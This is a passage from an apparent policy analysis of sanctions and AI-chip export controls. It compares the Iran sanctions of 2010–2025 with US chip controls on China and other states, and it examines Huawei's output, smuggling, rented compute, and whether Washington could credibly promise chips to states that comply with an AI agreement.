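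Iran did not give in quickly. It had begun enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in early 2010, well above the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors use, and it kept expanding its enrichment plants for the next three years. In November 2013 it agreed to stop enriching to 20 percent. The full 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms. In return, Iran got relief from most nuclear-related sanctions, and the other governments accepted that it could keep enriching at a low level. Its oil exports soon returned to 2.5 million barrels a day.

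Katzman (2022), in *Iran Sanctions*, reports that many experts credit the sanctions with contributing to the 2015 nuclear agreement. He adds that the sanctions arguably never changed Iran's core aims of regional influence and a large missile arsenal. The agreement covered neither, so joint pressure worked best on the demand that the other powers shared and were willing to make sacrifices for.

### Iran after 2018, with Europe opposed

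President Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, and by November the United States had restored its secondary sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement and tried to shield companies that traded with Iran. It updated its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation written in response to earlier American sanctions. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the listed American sanctions and gives them a right to recover damages (SIPRI 2020).

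Companies still left Iran. Clingendael's *European performance* names the shipping company Maersk and the airline KLM among those that pulled back, and attributes the statute's failure to companies' direct exposure to the American market. Even the European Investment Bank, which EU governments own, needed access to American financial markets. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it. It disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018 under American pressure, despite EU protests.

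The blocking statute was also hard to enforce. After the sanctions returned, Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Bank Melli sued, and in 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a company could normally end such a contract without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggested it was obeying American sanctions, it had to prove that it wasn't. The court also told the German judges to consider whether enforcing the statute would cost the company too much.

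Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX in 2019 to let companies trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed only one transaction before its ten shareholder governments dissolved it in March 2023 (AP's *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023)). That transaction was a sale of about €500,000 of medication for blood disorders, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking later deals for political reasons. INSTEX's failure is therefore not purely evidence of American power. But INSTEX dealt mainly in humanitarian goods, so it could not have replaced Iran's lost oil income even if Iran had cooperated.

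Iran's oil exports had fallen below a million barrels a day by January 2019, according to one count of tanker traffic, although tankers that switched off their tracking signals made any figure uncertain. Exports dropped further after Washington ended its remaining sanctions exemptions that May, and Europe's purchases stopped. Iran's exports later recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day in 2024, mostly because Chinese refiners were willing to buy.

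Iran expanded the nuclear programme that Washington wanted it to curb. It kept to the enrichment limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then passed the 3.67 percent cap in July 2019, returned to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. A bomb typically needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and most of the enrichment work is done by 60 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020) notes that Iran had also refused to begin talks with the United States on a revised agreement. By May 2025, Iran held about 400 kilograms of 60 percent uranium. The following month, Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

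| | 2010–2015 | From 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Security Council | Tightened sanctions in 2010 | Did not support the renewed American sanctions |
| European governments | Joined the pressure with their own oil embargo | Opposed the American sanctions and tried to shield companies |
| Large European companies | Mostly left Iran | Mostly left Iran |
| Iran's oil exports, barrels a day | From 2.5 million to 1.1 million | From 2.5 million to under 1 million in 2019, then about 1.5 million in 2024 |
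| Highest level of enrichment | Nearly 20 percent, then a cap of 3.67 percent | 3.67 percent until mid-2019, then 60 percent by 2021 |
| Iran's response | Negotiated limits and accepted inspections | Cut its compliance and refused talks on a revised agreement |

### Why the companies obeyed and Iran did not

An American penalty large enough to decide the matter for an airline could still be too small to move a government. KLM was weighing a few flights to Tehran against its business in the United States, so its choice was easy whatever its government thought of the sanctions. Iran's leaders were weighing lost income against the country's security and their own hold on power, and Iranians would see any concession they made under threat.

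Iran negotiated in the first period, when the pressure was joint, but the two periods differ in too many other ways to show how much allied consent contributed. The United States broke its own commitment in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping the agreement. Iran then had good reason to doubt that a new concession would bring lasting relief, and might have refused even if every European government had supported the sanctions. The Trump administration also asked for more than the 2015 agreement had, including limits on missiles.

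Iran's oil exports at first fell at least as far without European support for sanctions as they had with it, so that support probably didn't matter mainly by making sanctions hurt more. It seems more likely to have mattered through the deal offered to Iran, because European governments helped negotiate it and could promise relief from their own sanctions.

Europe's opposition to the American position did not last, either. In September 2025 the EU restored the sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 agreement. Tehran Bureau's *The EU's Iran-focused sanctions policy is dead in the water* treats this as the end of Europe's attempt to defy American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear breaches, so Iran's conduct probably did more than American pressure to change their minds. Allies who reject an American measure may still accept it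 later if the target's actions alarm them too.

### Which case chips resemble

At first, ASML's position looks more like KLM's than John Brown's, because the company needs American components to build its machines. Dutch ministers have not suggested that ASML should disobey an American order. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML would most likely comply while the Dutch government protested.

But the small number of companies makes a repeat of 1982 more feasible. In 2018 the EU could forbid thousands of companies to obey American sanctions, but it couldn't make them want Iranian customers, and any of them could cite commercial reasons for leaving. A Dutch government that wanted to resist would only have to deal with ASML. If it had the legal power, it could order ASML to deliver a particular machine, as Britain and France ordered their firms to deliver turbines. It could also offer to cover ASML's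 losses. ASML would find such an order much harder to evade than a general ban on complying with American controls.

Washington would also be reluctant to use its full power against ASML. American and Taiwanese factories need ASML's machines to make the chips that American companies sell, so a penalty that crippled ASML would hurt the United States too. A similar concern protected John Brown in 1982, but American officials had no comparable reason to protect a European company's trade with Iran. The threat to ASML is therefore less believable than the company's dependence on American parts suggests, unless Washington can find a penalty that hurts ASML without doing lasting damage.

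The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1983 that trade leverage requires either a near-monopoly on the goods or broad cooperation from other suppliers. The United States had neither for turbine rotors, because Alsthom-Atlantique could make them. No other company could replace ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. But ASML is Dutch, so the United States would control this near-monopoly only as long as the company obeyed.

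Obedient companies would also achieve more with chips than they did in Iran. Iran built its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so Maersk's departure cost it money but didn't stop any of them. If ASML withholds a machine from a Chinese factory, the factory has to make advanced chips without it. A chip embargo could therefore slow a state's AI development even if the state never complied, provided the state had no good substitute for what was withheld.

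Besides slower development, however, an AI agreement would require China to admit inspectors and stop dangerous training runs on chips it already owned. ASML and Nvidia cannot do either for China. If American officials enforced the agreement over allied objections, they could plausibly get the companies to obey while China still refused to admit inspectors.

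## How strong the chip leverage is and how long it may last

A chip embargo slows a country's AI development only while the country lacks a good substitute. China now makes its own AI chips, and its companies smuggle in American-designed ones and rent others abroad. If those sources gave China enough computing power, an agreement enforced through chip controls would look like American rule but secure little compliance.

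### How far behind Huawei is

Huawei designs the Ascend line, China's leading AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million of them that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because AI chips differ in power, Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
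| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one chip (Ascend 950, B300), in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and about 6 percent at the most favourable end of Epoch's range. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to make all year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips that year.

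Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use memory from that stockpile or from smugglers. Half use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next training chip forward by three quarters but admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

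Lithography is the longer-lasting limit. SMIC, which makes most Ascend chips, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines. It instead prints fine patterns in several passes on older deep-ultraviolet machines, which is slower and more expensive. It fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch thinks China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. An earlier breakthrough would upset most of these projections.

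Chip specifications can overstate or understate how well Huawei's chips compete with Nvidia's. Huawei's software is immature, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. But for some of the work of running a trained model, moving data quickly matters more than computing speed. If Huawei's best chip costs $20,000, it moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

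### Why a large gap may still leave China with enough

An agreement would have to stop dangerous training runs, which take a certain amount of computing power no matter who is ahead. Nvidia's output is therefore a better yardstick for a race than for an agreement. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all on Ascend chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, but about 5,000 times the size at which the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require monitoring.

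Better algorithms make chip leverage harder to maintain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. DeepSeek built a competitive model at much lower cost partly by managing memory better and using synthetic data. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which came close to the latest American models on benchmarks.

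Chip denial could keep China behind the United States for years and still be too weak to enforce a strict limit on how dangerous models can be. In a race, algorithmic progress also helps the side with more chips, so the American lead could survive it. But under an agreement that bans models above a fixed level of danger, each algorithmic improvement lets a state reach that level with fewer chips.

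### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. This figure combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, comes from tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains, mainly using indictments and press investigations. The second, about 700,000, comes from estimating sales by grey-market dealers inside China. The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

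In the largest American case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed many of them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts.

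Renting chips has been easier because it was legal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly over the internet on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent has rented Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in data centres mainly in Japan and Australia, according to Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting.

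ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in spring 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total. Most of this compute either came from Chinese chipmakers or was rented from cloud companies. The rented share is the least certain because cloud companies do not publish figures for their Chinese customers.

Washington is now trying to limit chip rentals. The remote-access rule that BIS announced on 16 November will require a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. It takes effect in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Until then, China's access to rented chips mostly reflects what Washington has chosen to allow, so it is poor evidence of how well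 a determined embargo would work.

### What the United States cannot do from Washington

To enforce the new rule, BIS has to know who is renting the chips, and data centre operators in countries such as Malaysia and Japan hold the customer records. Catching smugglers also requires help from other countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. The gap is visible in published data, but Malaysian customs officers would have to find and inspect the individual shipments.

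Licensing officers and servicing engineers are just as hard to replace. Dutch officials see ASML's licence applications before a machine leaves the country. Engineers who service it later can see whether the factory is using it as the buyer promised. BIS would depend on both groups to report anything suspicious.

The lasers in ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines wear out and need replacing. According to ChinaTalk, they usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. Japan could stop Gigaphoton's deliveries under its own law. The MATCH Act's wording leaves unclear whether American rules would stop them too, and ChinaTalk expects that an administration would probably not do more than the minimum. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might eventually supply a replacement.

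*Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory and chipmaking tools, and recommends that Washington offset what the controls cost those allies. ChinaTalk reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments have tacitly let the United States use the foreign direct product rule to stop banned tools from being smuggled through third countries. They seem to object less to American jurisdiction when it supports a decision they have already made.

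### Designing out American parts

Foreign suppliers could weaken US jurisdiction by removing American technology from their products. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that tighter controls encourage companies and governments to move away from supply chains linked to the United States. It compares chips to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying, partly because of concern about American control of its software. But the comparison is about buyers who worry about depending on a product, and it gives no example of a chipmaker or toolmaker that has redesigned a product to escape US rules.

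Such a redesign would be hard. ASML could perhaps buy more lasers from Gigaphoton for its older machines. But under the December 2024 rules, a single chip made with American equipment can be enough to bring a machine under US jurisdiction, so ASML would also need control chips from a factory with no American tools. Even then, the maker of those chips would probably have used American design software. Replacing the lasers, chips and software would take years, and Washington could penalise ASML in the meantime.

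The American hold on allied companies therefore looks fairly secure for now. The longer-term danger is that China will stop needing some of what American companies sell. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese tools for etching and depositing films are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though China could not quickly make enough of them. Applied Materials and Lam Research mainly sell tools of these kinds. China is further behind in lithography, which the Dutch company ASML dominates, and South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory. As China catches up elsewhere, more of the remaining leverage will depend on goods that allies make, so overriding their governments would become riskier.

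### China's own chokepoint

China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence for each shipment of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

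In October 2025 China added five more elements to its controls and extended them to certain foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese technology. The United States claims much the same authority through the foreign direct product rule. A magnet maker outside China could have needed a Chinese licence to sell to a customer in a third country, just as ASML may need an American one.

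China suspended the October rules for a year as part of the deal in which BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing rules were never suspended.

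On 24 November Beijing also extended its suspension of a near-ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January (People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). That was eight days after BIS announced the remote-access rule. China evidently did not think the rule worth breaking the truce over, but it kept the option of reimposing the near-ban within weeks.

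Chinese retaliation makes American threats harder to carry out. A US government that wanted to cut off chips for breaches of an AI agreement would have to expect shortages in its own car and weapons factories. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule partly to keep rare earths flowing, which shows that such pressure can work. But China's leverage has the same weakness as America's, because each use gives foreign buyers more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

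### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls argue that they created the market for Huawei's chips. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best products, they have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and their complaints help Huawei fix its software. Epoch considers this a real possibility but says the effect is still small. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero. CSIS says Beijing used the earlier controls to justify large investments in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

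Some other evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, but Chinese demand for AI was growing over the same years, which could also explain the increase. Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, says that American controls are accelerating self-sufficiency and reports that revenue at the memory maker CXMT rose 613 percent in a year. But CXMT's chief executive attributed the rise to new capacity, faster production and higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage.

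The best evidence that China would have pursued chip self-sufficiency even without US controls is that Beijing limited imports when Washington relaxed the controls. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and China restricted imports of the chip. According to the American think tank IFP, Nvidia reportedly paused production of the more powerful H200 for China in early March 2026, after making about 250,000, because it was waiting for Beijing's import approvals. Nvidia said later that month that it had approvals and would resume production. China had also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, years before the broad US controls.

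Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that some Chinese industry observers think the shift to domestic chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Even if they are right, the controls may be partly responsible for the shift, because Beijing turned away the H20 only after Washington had repeatedly changed what China could buy over three years. Without that experience, Beijing might have been happy to keep importing chips.

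The two sides are partly arguing about different effects of the controls. The controls have probably increased China's effort to make its own chips, but they have also denied it the machines and memory that would help that effort succeed sooner. So far the second effect looks larger, since Huawei nearly doubled its production in 2026 and still made less than 4 percent of what Nvidia did. That could change if Chinese memory and lithography improve. Enforcing an AI agreement through chips would add little to China's motive to make its own, because it is already trying so hard.

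### States with no chip industry

Indonesia or Kazakhstan cannot respond to a cut-off by making more chips at home. Epoch's customs data suggest that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. These other countries could turn to Huawei, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China. They could also rent computing power abroad, though members of a strict agreement could ban that too.

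The US has more leverage over these countries than over China, but it may lose that leverage sooner. China would need something close to Nvidia's output to compete at the frontier, while a small country needs only enough chips for its own data centres. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be far below Nvidia's output, but a tenth of Huawei's 2030 output would be more than its entire production in 2026, and Beijing could offer that tenth to states that stayed outside an American-led agreement.

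### What this does to p and L

In the joining condition, (p − q)L > g + d, L is the loss a state suffers when it cannot get chips from the agreement's members. Chinese chip exports would lower L. With the invented numbers used earlier, the state joined because the left side was 7 and the right side was 5. If Chinese chips could offset 30 percent of the loss, L would fall from 10 to 7 and the left side to 4.9, so the state would stay out. Smuggling and renting also weaken the incentive to join, because they lower p, the chance that a state loses its chip supply by staying out. Allied customs officers and data centre operators can raise p again if they are willing to help.

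For China, p is already high for the most advanced chips because US rules deny it access to them, so it would lose little more by staying outside an agreement. It could still lose rented chips, ASML's older machines and servicing for its existing tools, nearly all of which depend on other countries' companies. L is large for Chinese AI developers, who still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests that the government values access less, or is willing to give some up to build its own industry.

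A threat to withhold chips that China already cannot buy has little force on its own. Restoring access would be a larger inducement, because it would lower the chance that China goes without chips even after joining and complying. If China had a 90% chance of going without chips whether or not it joined and complied, chip access would give it no reason to join, however badly it needed the chips.

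## Whether Washington can promise to spare states that comply

An American offer to sell China advanced chips would work only if Chinese officials believed the chips would arrive once China complied and would keep coming. Malaysia or Brazil would need to believe that the United States would not cut them off while they kept the rules. American chip policy since 2022 gives all of them reasons for doubt.

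### Why a threat needs an assurance

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat "one more step and I shoot" stops people only if they believe the gunman won't shoot if they stop, because otherwise they have no reason to obey.

Schelling thought this assurance was harder to give when a threat aims to make someone act, which he called compellence, than when it aims to stop them from acting. A government that retreats a mile under threat has to worry that the other side will demand a second mile. Little besides the other side's long record of keeping such promises can reassure it in advance.

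An AI agreement would ask China to admit inspectors as well as refrain from certain training runs. BIS could stop issuing chip licences the day after an inspection, and China could not take back what the inspectors had learned about its data centres.

A believable assurance lowers q in the joining condition, (p − q)L > g + d, where q is the chance that a state loses its chips even though it joins and complies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that p and q are both 0.9 for China, L is 10 and g + d is 5. Making denial certain if China stays out would raise p to 1, but the left side would rise only from 0 to 1. A promise that lowered q to 0.3 would raise it to 6, and China would join.

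The promise also has to last. If Washington had a 10 percent chance each year of cutting off a state that complied, that state would have a 41 percent chance of losing its chips within five years. With p at 0.8, the left side would be 3.9 and the state would stay out. At 5 percent a year, the left side would be 5.7 and the state would join. This calculation somewhat overstates the loss, since a state cut off in the fifth year would already have had several years of supply.

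### The H20 and the H200

Washington has changed its mind several times about which Nvidia chips China may buy.

| Date | American decision |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens its limits, and Nvidia designs the H20 to fall below them |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration says it will grant H20 licences |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China |
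| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | BIS begins reviewing H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them |

The H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi in October 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). No step in the table depended on how China developed AI, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that access to chips depends on trade relations and Nvidia's lobbying.

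The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), places nearly all of its many conditions on the seller and the buyer. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and they may not delay American orders. An American laboratory must test samples on US soil before export. The rule gives the Chinese government no way to earn a larger supply or secure the existing one. BIS issued it without advance notice or public comment, as US law allows for export controls, and could withdraw it the same way.

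Officials also have wide discretion over individual licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A later official could just as easily press staff to slow approvals.

China has bought less than Washington would allow. In July 2026 deliveries were still negligible, even though BIS had licensed more buyers (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August under China's own import licences, but most of each buyer's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the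 quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne 2026), a Reuters story, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Even a fully credible offer would achieve little if Beijing doesn't want to depend on American chips on any terms. But Beijing may instead be unwilling to let its companies rely on chips that Washington could cut off again, and a firmer promise would then do more. The import limits fit both explanations. Nobody knows how China would respond to a secure supply of Nvidia's newest chips, because the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell.

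Selling access also leaves Washington with less to offer in any later agreement. Once it has let China buy a chip in exchange for a 25 percent payment, it can no longer offer access to that chip in return for inspections.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the deals that replaced it

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports to nearly the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips almost freely, while China and other states under a US arms embargo could import none. All other countries were in the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland as well as Yemen.

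Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. A company there could acquire up to about 320,000 if it met strict security standards and showed that it was reducing its dependence on Chinese suppliers. CSIS describes the aim as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier. It expects the richer ones with AI ambitions to resent being held back and having to depend on Washington's goodwill.

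The rule published terms on which a company could get more chips, but it gave countries no stated route into the top tier. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) urged officials to say that promotion was possible, partly so that developing countries would not think the policy excluded them permanently. It also advised against specifying exactly which reforms would earn promotion, to preserve US leverage. That vagueness may help an American negotiator get more from India, but it also makes India less likely to believe that reforms would earn it promotion.

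In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most middle-tier countries had reason to welcome this, since it removed their caps, so it was not a broken promise to them. But a Malaysian company that had started replacing Chinese equipment to qualify would have spent the money for nothing.

The administration turned to separate deals. In one announced that same month, the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home with American chips. The Carnegie Endowment had discussed going much further, by tying chips to tariff cuts, military spending or lighter regulation of American technology companies. It supported hard bargaining with the Gulf states but doubted that the State and Commerce departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of such deals. If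 Washington also demands investment or tariff cuts in return for chips, a state can pass every AI inspection and still be denied the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and brought in new controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS made it public, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027. The rule does the following:

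- **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.
- **American companies.** Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence in those five countries, if the exporter reports them.
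- **Remote computing.** Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.
- **Chip factories.** Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. Designers in countries that need licences now have fewer ways to show otherwise.
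- **Evasion.** BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

The threshold for remote computing is roughly 760 H100s, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of chip speed. It applies to linked data centres taken together, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A data centre also needs a licence if it passes the threshold after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

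Data centres had for years followed a different American position, that renting out computing power fell outside US export rules. BIS reached that conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Morrison Foerster adds that the new rule makes "contestable" claims about whether some past deployments were legal. An operator that took Chinese customers because American rules allowed it may therefore face questions about that earlier business as well as a deadline.

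The exception for American companies has a security rationale, since US authorities can easily punish them, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. Microsoft could import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor with identical security would have to apply for one. An AI agreement enforced this way would treat two equally compliant companies differently because of their nationality.

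### Malaysia's attempts to comply

A year before the rule, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about smuggling through Malaysia. He called the country a high-risk transit point but credited its officials with starting to crack down, and suggested that Washington help them screen the owners of new data centres. BIS now requires a licence for chip exports to Malaysia.

On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country's data centres should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects but was waiting for official notice of the requirements from Washington (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper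 records of who was buying AI chips and had asked Washington for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia could therefore be penalised for evasion it lacks the records to detect, unless BIS distinguishes governments that tolerate smuggling from those that fail to detect it.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He said he would not let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying that Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its chip and electronics industries. Malaysia seems willing to obey under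 pressure, but this condition has more to do with trade than with smuggling, and it is the kind of second demand that Schelling's retreating government would fear.

Good relations with Washington did not keep Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, off the list either. BIS may have had good evidence about Singapore, but the rule's summary describes how the Commerce Secretary can add a country without describing how one could be removed.

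### The case for keeping the controls flexible

American officials can reply that smuggling leaves them little choice. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chair, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

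Smugglers also respond to controls by moving elsewhere. After Washington imposed controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, and it may next shift to India or Latin America. If Washington promised never to add countries, smugglers would know where to go. Governments routinely adjust sanctions and trade concessions for diplomatic reasons, and an administration that could not relax its controls would have nothing to offer China. Washington has never promised China chips in return for limits on AI, so its past policy changes are only indirect evidence of whether it would keep such a promise.

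This is a good defence of changing which chips and routes the controls cover, but a weaker one of changing what a buyer must do to satisfy Washington. A Malaysian company can adapt to a new shipping inspection and still expect to get chips if it passes. It cannot plan in the same way if Washington may later require it to invest in the United States or break with Chinese partners. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and warns partner countries against entrusting their security to AI systems they don't control. Morrison Foerster sees a clearer pattern, in which BIS has expanded the controls intermittently since 2022. That makes policy more predictable, but the prospect of tighter controls would do little to reassure a state deciding whether to comply.

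### What could bind Washington

Congress could pass a law requiring BIS to license chip sales to any state that meets the agreement's terms. BIS could not then reverse the policy overnight, as it can with the January rule. But a later Congress could repeal the law or add conditions, and officials could delay licences without formally refusing them. The 1978 nuclear law promised reliable fuel supplies and also set the new conditions that ended American exports to India.

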